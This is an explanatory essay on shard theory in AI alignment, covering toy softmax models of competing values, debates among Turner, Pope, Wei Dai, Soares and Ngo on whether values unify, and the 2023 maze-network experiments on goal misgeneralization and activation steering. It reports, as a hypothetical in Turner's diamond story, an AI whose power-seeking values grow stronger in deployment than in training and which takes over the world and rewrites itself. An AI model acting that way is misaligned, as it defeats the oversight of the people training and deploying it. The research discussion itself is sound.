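Psychologists had also known for a century that animals and people learn to respond to particular settings. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares the theory with research on learning and finds that its emphasis on context resembles conditioning, in which a dog comes to salivate at a bell. ErisApprentice argues that the theory leaves out top-down influence, which can make learned values less dependent on the situation. For example, a person might read an argument about distant strangers, accept it, and start giving to charity without ever having been rewarded for doing so. Pope and Turner could answer that the person had a shard for acting on good arguments. That may be true, but such a shard would make the person's values much less tied to particular situations.

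### Putting numbers on a bid

Shard theory did not come with equations. In December 2022 the AI researcher Lawrence Chan, who was sympathetic to the project but had reservations about nearly every part of it, suggested a toy formula. Each shard produces one number, called a logit, and the agent follows the advice of shard i with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where zᵢ is the logit of shard i and the sum runs over all the shards. This function is called the softmax. It turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one, and gives larger numbers a larger share. Chan used it to illustrate how shards that stop being reinforced could lose influence to more strategic ones, but it works equally well for a change of situation.

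Suppose that a shopper has a sweets shard and a health shard. The health shard's logit is always 1, while the logit of the sweets shard depends on whether there are sweets in sight:

| Situation | Sweets logit | Health logit | Follows sweets shard | Follows health shard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the sweets aisle | 3 | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| Writing a shopping list at home | 0 | 1 | 27% | 73% |

The probability of following the sweets shard depends only on the difference between the logits. In the aisle the difference is 2, so the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. At home the difference is −1, and the probability falls to 1/(1 + e), or about 0.27.

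The shopper's choices shift systematically between the two situations, which is context dependence. They also vary by chance within each situation, as a language model's outputs vary from run to run. An experimenter who observed the shopper once in each place would see the same choice both times in about 32 per cent of cases, and might conclude that the setting made no difference. Repeated observations in each place would reveal the shift.

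The formula is one of several guesses about how shards combine. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) interprets shards as separable neural network circuits that act directly on the network's output. Under this interpretation, each shard adds to or subtracts from the score of every possible action, and the network applies the softmax last, to the total scores.

The two versions can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a baby can crawl to some juice, to a friendly adult, or to another adult who is holding juice. The juice shard gives these options scores of 3, 0 and 2, and the company shard gives them 0, 3 and 2. If the scores are added, the totals are 3, 3 and 4, and the baby goes to the adult with the juice about 58 per cent of the time. If the baby instead follows one shard at a time and picks the option that shard scores highest, it never goes to the adult with the juice. Shard theory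 as Pope and Turner presented it doesn't settle which version is right.

Evidence that real networks or brains work in either way was mixed. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* cites the basal ganglia, the action-selecting structures that Sotala used in his model of bidding, as potential evidence for shard theory and probably part of its inspiration. It also notes that many learning algorithms are consistent with signals for reward prediction errors, the gaps between the reward an animal expected and the one it got. Finding such signals in the brain therefore doesn't show that the brain learns in the way shard theory requires.

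### Shards are not committee members

Each member of Wentworth's committee has a consistent ranking of outcomes and a permanent veto. A shard may lack both, because it can be inactive most of the time and may consist of a few habits that never form a ranking. Pope and Turner estimated that most shards are optimizers only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. Chan added that some subagent models allow for desires built in by evolution, whereas shard theory requires every shard to have come from past reinforcement.

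The contrast with shard theory is weaker for Sotala's subagent model. He pointed out to Chan that the subagents in his model could also stay inactive until triggered, and that some of them ran on habit without planning. Chan agreed that this was closer to shard theory than to the committee models he had in mind.

Advocates of shard theory also describe some shards in terms that suggest full subagents. *shard theory*, an introductory page on the forum LessWrong, says that large networks may contain shards intelligent enough to negotiate with one another. Critics complained that the theory begins with shards as simple as thermostats and ends with shards that negotiate, but explains little about how the first kind develops into the second.

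An example with three options shows why the distinction matters in an experiment. Take the three rankings that led to a cycle under majority voting, with A, B and C for work, rest and exercise, and grant for simplicity that shards can have full rankings too:

- Part 1: A, B, C
- Part 2: B, C, A
- Part 3: C, A, B

If the parts form a committee with vetoes, the agent refuses every trade, because at least one part would lose by it.

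Suppose the parts are shards and each choice activates only one of them. A choice between A and B activates part 1, which favours A. A choice between B and C activates part 2, which favours B. A choice between C and A activates part 3, which favours C. The agent then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that exposes it to a money pump.

Whether the agent's answers form a cycle depends on which shard determines the answer to each question. There are six ways to match a different shard to each of the three questions, and three of them produce a cycle. If the same shard determines every answer, there is never a cycle. The pattern is harder to see when the shard is selected at random. If the three shards have equal logits, each is equally likely to determine any answer, and the answers form a cycle a third of the time, compared with a quarter if coin tosses determined them.

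Shard theory therefore allows the cycles that a committee with vetoes rules out, but it doesn't require them. It implies that any cycle caused by the questions should be repeatable. If the choice between B and C activates part 2 today, it should do so again tomorrow. Rephrasing the question to resemble the situations that strengthened a different shard should be able to break the cycle.

Pope and Turner's remark about small inconsistencies doesn't rule out such cycles, because it concerns a baby that wavers in the middle of a plan and loses its juice as a result. Someone who gives conflicting answers to three questions on three different days may never lose any reward for it, so training wouldn't remove the conflict. On this reading, inconsistency should survive mainly between situations that training never brought together, or where it didn't reduce reward. Pope and Turner didn't state that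 as a prediction. Without one, supporters could cite the remark to explain a coherent system and the shards to explain an incoherent one.

### What counts as a shard

Pope and Turner define a shard as the computations that become active in certain contexts because of similar reinforcement events in the past. The definition does not specify how similar the events have to be. A child who has drunk both apple juice and orange juice could have one juice shard, a separate shard for each juice, or one shard for all sweet drinks. Chan knew of no precise definition and no procedure for listing an agent's shards from a description of the agent. He thought that a formal version, even a very simple one, should be a priority.

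A later proposal describes how such a procedure might work for a neural network. Each reinforcement learning update adjusts the network's parameters, the many internal numbers that training changes. Researchers could record these adjustments and use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break them into a small number of recurring patterns. Each pattern would then count as a shard. This would give "similar reinforcement events" a definite meaning, but each adjustment can contain as many numbers as the network has parameters, so recording and analysing enough of them would take a lot of storage and computation. The adjustments also might not break down into a few patterns.

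Without a definition, the theory has many free parameters. A theorist can choose which shards there are, what activates them, how strongly each one bids, and how the bids combine. In the shopper's case, every logit in the table was made up to produce the desired result.

Turner answers that a theorist can't attribute just any behaviour to a shard, because a person's reinforcement history limits which shards they could have. People in psychology experiments have followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. On shard theory, they obeyed because parents and teachers had rewarded them for deferring to people like him. Nobody has a similar history with chihuahuas, so the theory predicts that people won't become unusually obedient around them. Turner thinks that even such obvious facts need an explanation.

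The 2022 essay makes the same argument with sunflowers. Suppose someone reports that people become timid, and easier to sell things to, when surrounded by tall sunflowers. A shard for this would form only if people had been rewarded for being timid near sunflowers. They are more likely to have been rewarded for looking at the flowers or walking to a field where they grow. So there should be no such shard, and the report should be false.

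The argument shows that shard theory rules something out, but almost nobody would have expected sunflowers to make people timid anyway. The theory would gain more from ruling out something that a rival theory predicted. Turner's constraint also works only when someone knows the reinforcement history independently of the behaviour. An adult has decades of unrecorded experience, so a theorist could always imagine a past event that made someone timid around sunflowers.

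In October 2024, Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct, but he wished he had called it the "shard frame" and set out its claims one by one. That would have made it easier to see which had failed. He also thought a formal theory was possible.

Small trained networks are in one respect better than people for testing shard theory, because researchers can know exactly which situations appeared in a network's training and which actions were rewarded. Turner relied on this when he studied a maze-solving network in 2023. Language models are harder to study this way, because much of their training consists of predicting text and there are far too many examples to review one by one. In his 2024 retrospective, Turner found it harder to reason about the shards of a chatbot such as Google's Gemini Pro than about those of a person or the maze network.

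## What the theories said about values becoming unified

Shard theory explains how an agent's values come to differ between situations, but its supporters did not expect all those differences to last. Between 2022 and 2024 they described several ways a capable agent's shards might merge or one shard might take over from the rest. Most of this was published before 2025, when researchers measured whether language models' preferences become more coherent with scale.

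### How one shard can take over

Some shards are little more than reflexes, but agentic shards pursue their goals strategically across situations and can steer the agent away from situations that activate other shards. In December 2022, Lawrence Chan listed nine main theses of shard theory, the fifth of which was that agentic shards would end up in control. In his example, a "be healthy" shard steers someone away from a candy store, where the candy shard would have become active and been strengthened by reward.

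Chan's softmax formula shows how the balance shifts. The shopper described earlier had a sweets shard with a logit of 3 in the sweets aisle and 0 at home, and a health shard with a logit of 1 in both places. If the shopper starts avoiding the aisle, the sweets shard gets no more rewards, so its logits stay the same. Meanwhile, the rewards of eating well would raise the health shard's logit by, say, half a point a week.

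| Weeks | Health logit | Chance of following the sweets shard in the aisle | Chance of following it at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 3 | 50% | 5% |
| 8 | 5 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 7 | 2% | 0.1% |

After twelve weeks the gap between the two settings has shrunk from 61 percentage points to about 2, but the sweets shard is as sensitive to its surroundings as it ever was. Walking into the aisle still multiplies the odds that the shopper follows it by e³, or about 20. The gap is small because the odds at home are now so low that they remain low even after being multiplied by 20. An experimenter might wrongly conclude from the small gap that the shopper now has one stable set of values.

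The table is based on the assumption that rewards earned at home also strengthen the health shard in the aisle. Shard theory gives a reason to doubt this, because it ties a shard's strength to the situations that reinforced it. If the health shard's logit in the aisle is still 1 after twelve weeks, a shopper who wanders in will follow the sweets shard 88 per cent of the time, as before. An agentic shard can take over everywhere only if training has strengthened it in many kinds of situation.

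The agent must also be able to choose where it goes. A network that learns by predicting a fixed collection of text can't avoid passages that would strengthen a rival shard, so this mechanism should matter more for AI systems that act in an environment and learn from the results.

Chan thought regularization might speed up the process. Regularization is any pressure during training towards simpler networks, and it may remove circuits that a network no longer uses. He expected agents to become more coherent over time, but he wasn't sure that their shards would compete for control, and thought they might merge instead.

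### The values handshake

In Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a detailed story about training an AI to want diamonds, the AI's values merge. Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. The developers start with a large network that already has a concept of diamonds and reward it for approaching them. They then give it harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, each of which ends with the AI near a diamond.

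The AI ends up with a strong diamond shard, but also shards for seeking power, getting reward, playing games and pleasing people. One part of the diamond shard favours acquiring diamonds and is active in most situations, while another favours looking at diamonds and is active only when some are nearby.

As the AI improves, it learns about its own shards, because it can't predict the future well without predicting its own actions. Turner compares this to someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If they plan to walk past a bag on the way out of the house and don't know about the craving, they will wrongly predict that they'll leave without eating any.

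Suppose the AI stops to look at some nearby diamonds and misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it had acquired those first, it could have looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Both parts of the diamond shard would have done at least as well, and one of them better. Turner's AI notices conflicts like this and rewrites itself to remove them, until it has one utility function that applies in every situation. He calls this a "values handshake". Wentworth and Lorell's argument that committee members would sign contracts, published the following year, has the same logic.

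Only the shards active at the time take part in the handshake, so the AI's final values could depend on the situation it was in when it settled them.

Turner places the handshake very late, after his AI understands its own training, has taken over the world and can change itself safely. Until then, its lack of unity endangers its own plans. For example, the diamond shard might govern it during training, while the power-seeking shard becomes more active in deployment. That comes close to forecasting that an AI's values will differ between training and deployment. But Turner offered it as one of several problems the AI would have to solve, in a story whose details he said he was making up.

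In December 2022 he added that the story was not about a pure diamond maximizer. He thought it would be extremely hard to produce an agent that ends up optimizing a single simple quantity. The utility function that comes out of a handshake could give weight to diamonds, games and power, so an AI with unified values might still want many things.

### Turner's exchange with Wei Dai

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on digital money and decision theory, asked Turner whether an agent made of shards wouldn't eventually turn into something like an expected-utility maximizer, since the shards might compromise or some might overpower the others. Turner, who described the exchange as recent in March 2024, replied that he did expect "a wide range of shard-based mind-structures" to settle into maximizing expected utility, though he considered this a fairly mild claim.

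Turner's example was a person who cares about dogs and diamonds. The dog shard makes this person daydream about dogs at work, so they do worse and end up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. Daydreaming less would serve even the dog shard's goal. Turner argued that, given enough time and ability to modify itself, such a mind will find a way of making decisions that doesn't undermine its own goals.

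Turner called the claim mild because the shards would choose the utility function. They would reject a function if they foresaw results they disliked, such as half the universe filled with tiny dog-like patterns and the other half with diamond-like ones. The agent also wouldn't spend much computation on strange situations it never expected to meet, so it would become coherent mainly in the situations it did expect. Turner set aside the practical difficulties of self-modification and outside influences that might change the agent's values along the way.

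Wei Dai wondered why the shards would stop before forming an explicit utility function that fully represented their values. Such a function seemed to him the surest way to prevent further conflict, and it would make merging with other agents easier. He thought this outcome was the best guess about advanced AI, though he didn't claim it was inevitable.

Unification also worried him. Individual shards may not be very intelligent, so they could pick a bad utility function. A function that suited the AI's shards might not suit people, whose values may differ from the AI's in kind or in relative strength. Competition might also push AI systems to become more like maximizers before they were ready, or to build others that were more competitive but riskier. If he is right, signs that an AI's values are unifying are a reason for more caution, even if each value looks harmless on its own.

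### Pope's forecast that AI would stay flexible

Turner's co-author, Quintin Pope, had changed his view in the other direction. In June 2023 he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that he used to expect shards to make every trade that would benefit them all, but now thought that working out those trades would take far too much computation.

Shards are active in different contexts, so a fair bargain between them requires predicting which contexts the agent will meet and how much each shard will matter in each one. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with the number of features in which they can differ. Twenty yes-or-no features allow about a million contexts, and 40 allow about a trillion. An agent that predicted its future contexts wrongly would give some shards too much weight.

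When Filan asked, Pope confirmed his prediction that future machine learning systems would not optimize for roughly the same thing in every context. He thought developers might be able to build a system that did, but would find it useless. He described a language model that had received too much training to sound positive and steered every conversation towards a wedding party. Filan objected that connecting every topic to weddings takes some flexibility. Pope answered that when the model couldn't make the connection, it ended the document and started a new one about a wedding.

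This is the clearest forecast that either founder of shard theory made about the unity of future AI systems. It specifies a direction and contradicts the older expectation that an AI would pursue one goal everywhere, and Pope stated it well before the 2025 measurements. But the word "useless" is vague enough that supporters could dismiss a single-minded system as not useful enough to count.

The forecast also concerns whether a model pursues one goal everywhere, which is a stronger property than having coherent preferences. A model could rank outcomes consistently in every conversation and still write code for one user and poetry for the next. More coherence in a model's stated preferences would make Pope's picture less plausible, but it would not show that the model pursues the same goal in every context.

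Pope also counted the context-dependence of the language models of the time as a success for shard theory. This was a retrodiction, because users had already seen how much a prompt could change a model's behaviour. Elsewhere in the interview, he acknowledged that most of the theory's successes were things people already knew about humans.

The two founders, Pope and Turner, disagreed less than it first appears, because both of their arguments imply that inconsistencies should last longest in unusual situations. Pope thought a complete bargain would take too much computation, and Turner thought an agent wouldn't become coherent about situations it never expected to face. Neither offered the shared implication as a forecast, but researchers could test it by comparing how consistently a model chooses in familiar and unfamiliar situations.

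### Which values would survive

Nate Soares criticised the diamond story within days of its publication in October 2022. He accepted that a reflective AI would resolve its internal conflicts, but objected that nobody could tell in advance how it would do so.

Soares pointed out that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or might decide that nearby people deserve no more concern than distant ones get now. The strongest feeling doesn't always prevail, either. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease may survive reflection when the enjoyment doesn't. So he saw no reason to expect that an AI with a diamond shard among many others would end up wanting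 diamonds.

Turner replied that a strong diamond shard would oppose any utility function if it could foresee that the function would produce no diamonds. He agreed that strength alone wasn't enough. A shard also has to be active in many situations, including while the agent is thinking about itself, or other shards may plan around it and remove it. This answers part of the objection, but it makes the outcome depend on which shards are active during reflection, and Turner admitted that the worry remained.

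Readers of the exchange suggested two ways to narrow this down. One expected shards for seeking power or doing science to have an advantage because they would be closely tied to the planning machinery that first makes reflection possible. An urge to eat ice cream on sight has no such ties, so the rest of the mind can work around it. Another reader noted that in shard theory, reflection is a context like any other. Developers could therefore put the AI in situations that make it reflect and reward it for the right conclusions, strengthening the shards they want to be active there. Both suggestions are easier to test experimentally than the original story.

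### Ngo's alternatives

Around March 2024, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, complained that shard theory was neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restated what many machine learning researchers already assume, that neural networks are collections of heuristics, or rules of thumb. He wrote that its supporters were so keen to argue against the expected-utility maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, which was how rational agents emerge from collections of shards.

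Turner answered that he had written about this in the diamond story and in the exchange with Wei Dai. He had conceded "a substantial gap" to another critic who made the same complaint. He told Ngo that online debates about the basics had worn him out. Further theory had also come to seem less important to him when he hadn't yet confirmed that real AI systems develop several shards for different situations, and he had decided to look for experimental results instead.

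Ngo had given his own answer in *Value systematization* (October 2023), which describes how an agent can come to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, someone who cares above all about maximizing welfare. If honesty was one of the person's original values, it may now matter only as a means, and they may lie whenever that seems useful. In shard theory's terms, negotiation between shards can leave some with almost no power.

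Neural networks have a known bias towards simple solutions, which favours one broad value over many narrow ones. But training also changes a network in small steps, which tends to preserve the values the agent already has.

A commenter asked why an agent that cares about three things would replace them with a fourth, rather than use the fourth as a shortcut. Ngo replied that separate values often conflict or don't settle what to do, and a broader value can guide the agent in those cases. That is a reason for some change, but it doesn't show how much an agent would give up to make its values more unified.

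*Value systematization* does not name a measurable trend. Ngo also describes an opposite process, in which values become narrower. For example, an AI that wants resources in general might end up wanting only money if it then trains only in settings where money is the sole resource. He suspects that AI systems will systematize their values less than people do, because they have more room to store complicated values. New situations might trigger systematization, much as a politician may think seriously about what to do with power only after winning an election. Tests in familiar settings would then miss it, and Ngo says that systematization seems hard to predict or detect.

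In 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he began developing an account he calls coalitional agency, in which an agent is a coalition of cooperating subagents. He wanted the theory to be "scale-free", meaning that it applies at many levels of abstraction.

Coalitional agency differs from the earlier accounts on whether a mature agent will have a single utility function. Suppose two subagents share a cake and the agent maximizes the sum of their shares. Every division gives the same total, so if one subagent is slightly easier to serve, it gets the whole cake. Defenders of utility functions reply that both subagents could accept this in advance, because either might turn out to be the easier one to serve. Ngo thinks this arrangement quickly fails when bargaining is even slightly less than ideal.

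He draws on geometric rationality, a group of ideas that involve multiplying where standard theory adds. If the coalition multiplies the subagents' expected shares, giving either of them the whole cake scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing a coin for it scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The coalition therefore prefers the coin toss to either certain outcome. An expected-utility maximizer can't have this preference, because it values a fair coin toss at the average of the two outcomes, which is never higher than the better one.

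One critic argued that such a coalition would be unstable, since its members could pick a leader at random, who would then maximize its own utility. Ngo compared this to countries that fall into dictatorship and tend to be overtaken by those that don't. The random choice of a leader could in principle provide a test, but Ngo did not tie coalitional agency to any measured trend. He accepted that it was still a philosophical hypothesis and needed much more mathematical structure. As of March 2026, he asked only that his students aim for a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting (*Richard Ngo*, his page for the research mentoring programme MATS).

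### The missing threshold

A theory that expects disunity first and unity later can explain almost any result unless someone specifies in advance the date, model size or training condition at which the change should come. Without that, supporters can say that a large model's shards have begun to merge if its preferences turn out to be coherent, and that the merging hasn't started if they turn out to depend on context.

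None of the theorists specified precisely when values would become unified. Chan's thesis requires agentic shards, but he had no procedure for finding them. Turner named time, reflection and the ability to self-modify as factors, but didn't say how much of each was needed. Ngo named a pressure towards simplicity and an opposing pressure towards conservatism, but didn't say which would be stronger in which kinds of network.

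Turner's conditions still exclude a language model that answers questions with fixed parameters, because it isn't rewriting itself and so can't be carrying out the handshake he described. If such models become more coherent as developers make them larger, the likelier cause is training, perhaps through the bias towards simplicity that Ngo described or the penalties for small inconsistencies that Pope and Turner mentioned in 2022.

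The older view has the same weakness, since its supporters can blame any incoherence on too little optimization. Researchers who measure a rise in coherence therefore can't use it to decide between the two views unless they also learn what caused the rise or which inconsistencies remain.

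## Predictions registered before an experiment: the maze network of 2023

In early 2023 Alex Turner tested shard theory on a small neural network that moves a mouse through mazes in search of cheese. This is the only case in which shard theorists recorded predictions in advance. Turner's team members wrote down predictions as they worked, and before publishing any results he invited outsiders to do the same.

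### A mouse that sometimes ignores the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, along with fourteen others, to study goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. It has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by applying the same small filters across it. At each step the network receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of four directions and for staying put. It has no memory, so its choice depends only on the current picture.

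The mouse always starts at the bottom left. During training the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. By the end of training the mouse got the cheese almost every time.

Once the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In one maze it got to three tiles from the cheese, then turned away towards that corner.

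The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many of them, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate at a fork, which Turner calls a decision square. The mouse's choice there shows which of the two attracts it more.

Training rewarded moves towards cheese that was near the corner and, at the fork, usually near the mouse as well. Shard theory therefore suggests that a cheese shard should be strongest, and the mouse most likely to choose the cheese over the corner, in mazes where the cheese is similarly placed.

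### The questionnaire

In early March 2023 Turner, writing as TurnTrout, posted *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. His team had finished its first round of experiments but hadn't published anything. He wanted to guard against hindsight bias, his readers' and his own, and promised to share the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches.

He asked for probabilities on several dozen claims. Some were about which distances in a maze would affect the mouse's choice, and others about how far the team could redirect the mouse by editing the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a picture. One question asked which of three descriptions fits the network:

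- It has a single objective and plans for it "in some reasonable sense".
- It has several contextually activated goals.
- It has something weirder than either.

The single objective is closest to the older expectation about capable AI, and the several goals are what shard theory predicts.

One reader put 10 per cent on a single objective, 60 per cent on several goals and 30 per cent on something weirder. Another gave the same options 10, 20 and 70 per cent. A third put half a per cent on a single objective and 99 per cent on something weirder, but gave no number for several goals because that depended on the definition. A later respondent, who had studied a network trained on a related game, thought a single objective likely and gave 80, 15 and 5 per cent. So the early respondents who gave numbers already thought a single objective unlikely, and ruling it out would not have surprised them.

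The respondent who gave 80 per cent to a single objective also gave 85 per cent to Turner's team concluding that the network combined at least two sub-policies, one for cheese and one for the corner. The answers are compatible because the second figure was a forecast of the team's own conclusion, which the team would also judge. Another respondent wrote "conclude what you want%" instead of a number.

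One reader suggested improving the format by having forecasters write down what they expect both if an assumption holds and if it doesn't. Otherwise, the reader pointed out, forecasters whose predictions fail can easily explain the error away and keep their favorite assumptions. Turner's questionnaire did not link shard theory to its questions in this way, so no particular answer would have counted as a failure of the theory.

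### What predicted the mouse's choice

The main results appeared on 11 March. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict from the layout of a maze whether the mouse would get the cheese. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the maze's features into a probability. They fitted it on 8,000 mazes and tested it on another 2,000.

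Four distances turned out to be useful:

- Path distance: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese.
- Straight-line distance: the distance from the fork to the cheese, ignoring walls.
- Cheese-to-corner distance: the straight line from the cheese to the top-right square.
- Fork-to-corner distance: the straight line from the fork to the top-right 5 × 5 region.

With these, the regression was right 83.3 per cent of the time. The mouse got the cheese in 69.1 per cent of the mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right that often. The regression reduced the error rate of that guess by nearly half.

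This shows that the mouse's choices varied systematically with the situation. It doesn't yet show that the network has shards, because distances would also help predict the choices of a much simpler agent. An agent that puts fixed values on the cheese and the corner, and discounts each by the same factor for each step away it is, will often skip distant cheese.

But only the number of steps matters to this agent, so cheese 12 steps away is worth the same whether it is just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. Under shard theory, cheese just behind a wall should attract the mouse more, because it looks more like the cheese the mouse found in training. Before the project began, Turner had proposed checking whether straight-line distance matters after controlling for path distance. This was the only behavioural experiment he proposed in advance, and the team wrote that they had used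 shard theory to predict the effect. In the March regression, greater straight-line distance made the mouse less likely to get the cheese, as they had predicted.

The team expected the mouse to be more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was near the corner, because such a fork resembles training. The regression showed the opposite. A commenter suggested, without invoking shards, that a mouse far from the corner has a long walk to get there, which makes the cheese relatively attractive. One outsider had given the team's expectation only a 35 per cent chance, remarking that the distance from fork to corner "doesn't really matter". A second look at the data supported the outsider's view.

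### The straight-line effect on a second look

A reader, Dan Braun, warned that the four distances were probably correlated. When two features rise and fall together, a regression can't reliably separate their effects, and it may give one of them the wrong sign. The correlation between path distance and straight-line distance turned out to be 0.886.

In April, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent* (Grietzer and Turner, 2023) repeated the analysis more carefully on 5,239 mazes with a fork. Grietzer and Turner started with eleven measures of closeness and kept the six that beat the baseline on their own. They then fitted all six together on 2,000 random splits of the data and looked for coefficients that kept the expected sign. Three distances passed this test, but fork-to-corner distance was not among them. They concluded that its apparent effect was a statistical artefact.

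The three remaining distances gave an accuracy of 82.4 per cent, against 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese". Leaving out either straight-line distance or path distance lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, so the two at first seemed to matter about equally. But when Grietzer and Turner ran the network through a new batch of 10,000 mazes, leaving out straight-line distance did not lower accuracy. Their other findings, such as which distances predicted best, held up.

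Editing mazes by hand gave similar results. When the researchers lengthened the path to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards it. Changing only the straight-line distance is harder, and their few attempts gave mixed results. They were confident that path distance and cheese-to-corner distance mattered, but had only weak evidence that straight-line distance did. Turner wrote that the main thing he would have changed about the March post was its presentation of the straight-line effect as a headline result.

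In October, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published a formal paper with the same title as the March post, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They were more confident again, writing that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. They reported that their conclusions held on another 10,000 mazes and didn't mention the batch in which straight-line distance had added nothing. An appendix is more cautious and includes a useful new test, in which they fitted the same three distances to thirteen of Langosco's networks, trained with the cheese in top-right regions from 3 × 3 up to 15 × 15 squares.

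| Distance | Coefficient in March | Coefficient in April | Accuracy lost without it in April | Sign in the thirteen networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner | −2.786 | −1.405 | 6.5 points | Negative in all |
| Path | −1.084 | −0.577 | 0.5 points | Negative in all |
| Straight line | −0.623 | −0.516 | 0.7 points | Negative in nine, zero in three, positive in one |
| Fork to corner | +1.326 | Dropped | – | – |

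The authors warn against reading much into the size of the coefficients, but the signs are informative. The effect Turner predicted from shard theory is the only one of the three that doesn't appear in every network, and in two of the nine where it does, the coefficient is close to zero. This is a poor result for the theory's most distinctive prediction, although each regression used only about 550 mazes and could easily have missed a small real effect.

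Even a strong straight-line effect would have been ambiguous evidence for shards. One outsider predicted the effect from the network's architecture, because convolutional layers can easily learn a rule like "go to the cheese when it is nearby in the picture". This person had talked to the team about the results, so the prediction wasn't fully independent, but the reasoning doesn't require shards.

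The distance between the cheese and the top-right corner had by far the strongest effect on whether the mouse went for the cheese. In one maze the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese on its way to the corner. In another, where the cheese is much farther from the corner, it won't go two squares out of its way. Shard theory should predict this, because the mouse only ever found cheese near the corner in training. But the team didn't say that anyone had predicted it beforehand, and it surprised outsiders less than it might have. The outsider who doubted the fork-to-corner effect gave this effect a probability of 90 per cent.

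A single utility function might also explain the network's behavior. Grietzer and Turner sketched an agent that gains some value on every turn from being close to the corner, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future, and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent loses little value by fetching cheese near the corner, because it stays close to the corner, but fetching cheese at the bottom of the maze means spending many turns farther away, where it gains less value. Grietzer and Turner doubted that a model like this would fit the detailed data. They thought it deserved a fair test but didn't carry one out.

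### Editing the network's goals

The team also tried to change the mouse's behaviour from inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels, which makes 32,768 activations in all. Turner's first idea was to record these activations for a maze with the cheese in it, record them again with the cheese removed, and take the difference:

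cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

Both recordings have the mouse at its starting square, but the team subtracted the same vector at every step as the mouse moved. In a hundred mazes, the median probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and it usually went to the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect wasn't due to general damage.

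Peli Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location from the mouse. This explains why the vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of that location. It also explains why adding the vector did almost nothing, since a mouse that already sees the cheese gains nothing from seeing it more clearly. If subtracting the vector had removed a desire for cheese, as it first seemed to, adding it should have made the mouse want cheese more. Grietzer's description was often good, but in a few mazes the edited network behaved differently from an unedited one with no cheese to find.

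A separate vector for the top-right corner is better evidence of distinct goals. Adding it drew the mouse more strongly towards the corner. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects, as we would expect if separate parts of the network produce the two attractions. But subtracting the corner vector didn't make the mouse avoid the corner, so this vector didn't simply strengthen or weaken a goal either.

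The most striking result came from changing a single activation. Grietzer had noticed that channel 55 contains positive numbers where the cheese is and mostly negative ones elsewhere. Turner guessed that moving the positive numbers would move the mouse. He set one activation in the channel to 5.5, and the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching place in the maze. This worked best for targets towards the upper right. Turner admitted that "in a fit of passion" he hadn't recorded a prediction before trying it.

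Ten other channels also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested all eleven by replacing their activations with ones from a different maze. The replacement changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 per cent when it was somewhere else. So the channels mostly carry information about where the cheese is, but they also carry some other information.

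Mini and colleagues measured how well they could steer the mouse by calculating the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct move along the direct route to a target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all eleven. These figures are probabilities per move, not rates of reaching the target. A mouse that makes each correct move with probability 0.65 completes a ten-step route without a mistake only about 1 per cent of the time, although it can still wander back and arrive later. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, which suggests that the team hadn't found all the relevant parts of the network.

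A commenter asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese rather than a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually reduce to parts that aren't motivations, such as a channel that attracts the mouse to wherever it marks the cheese. Grietzer added that different channels seem to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. That may be true, but steering the mouse is limited evidence against a single utility function, because an agent with one would also change course if someone edited its belief about the location of the thing it wanted.

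### How to score the predictions

The team had expected to find two goals, one for cheese and one for the top-right corner, and they treated anything else the mouse did as an exception. In several mazes, for example, it settled well below the top-right region even though nothing blocked its way. Shortly before publication, they decided that treating such behavior as an exception had been a mistake and that the network's goals were "richer" than the two they had expected.

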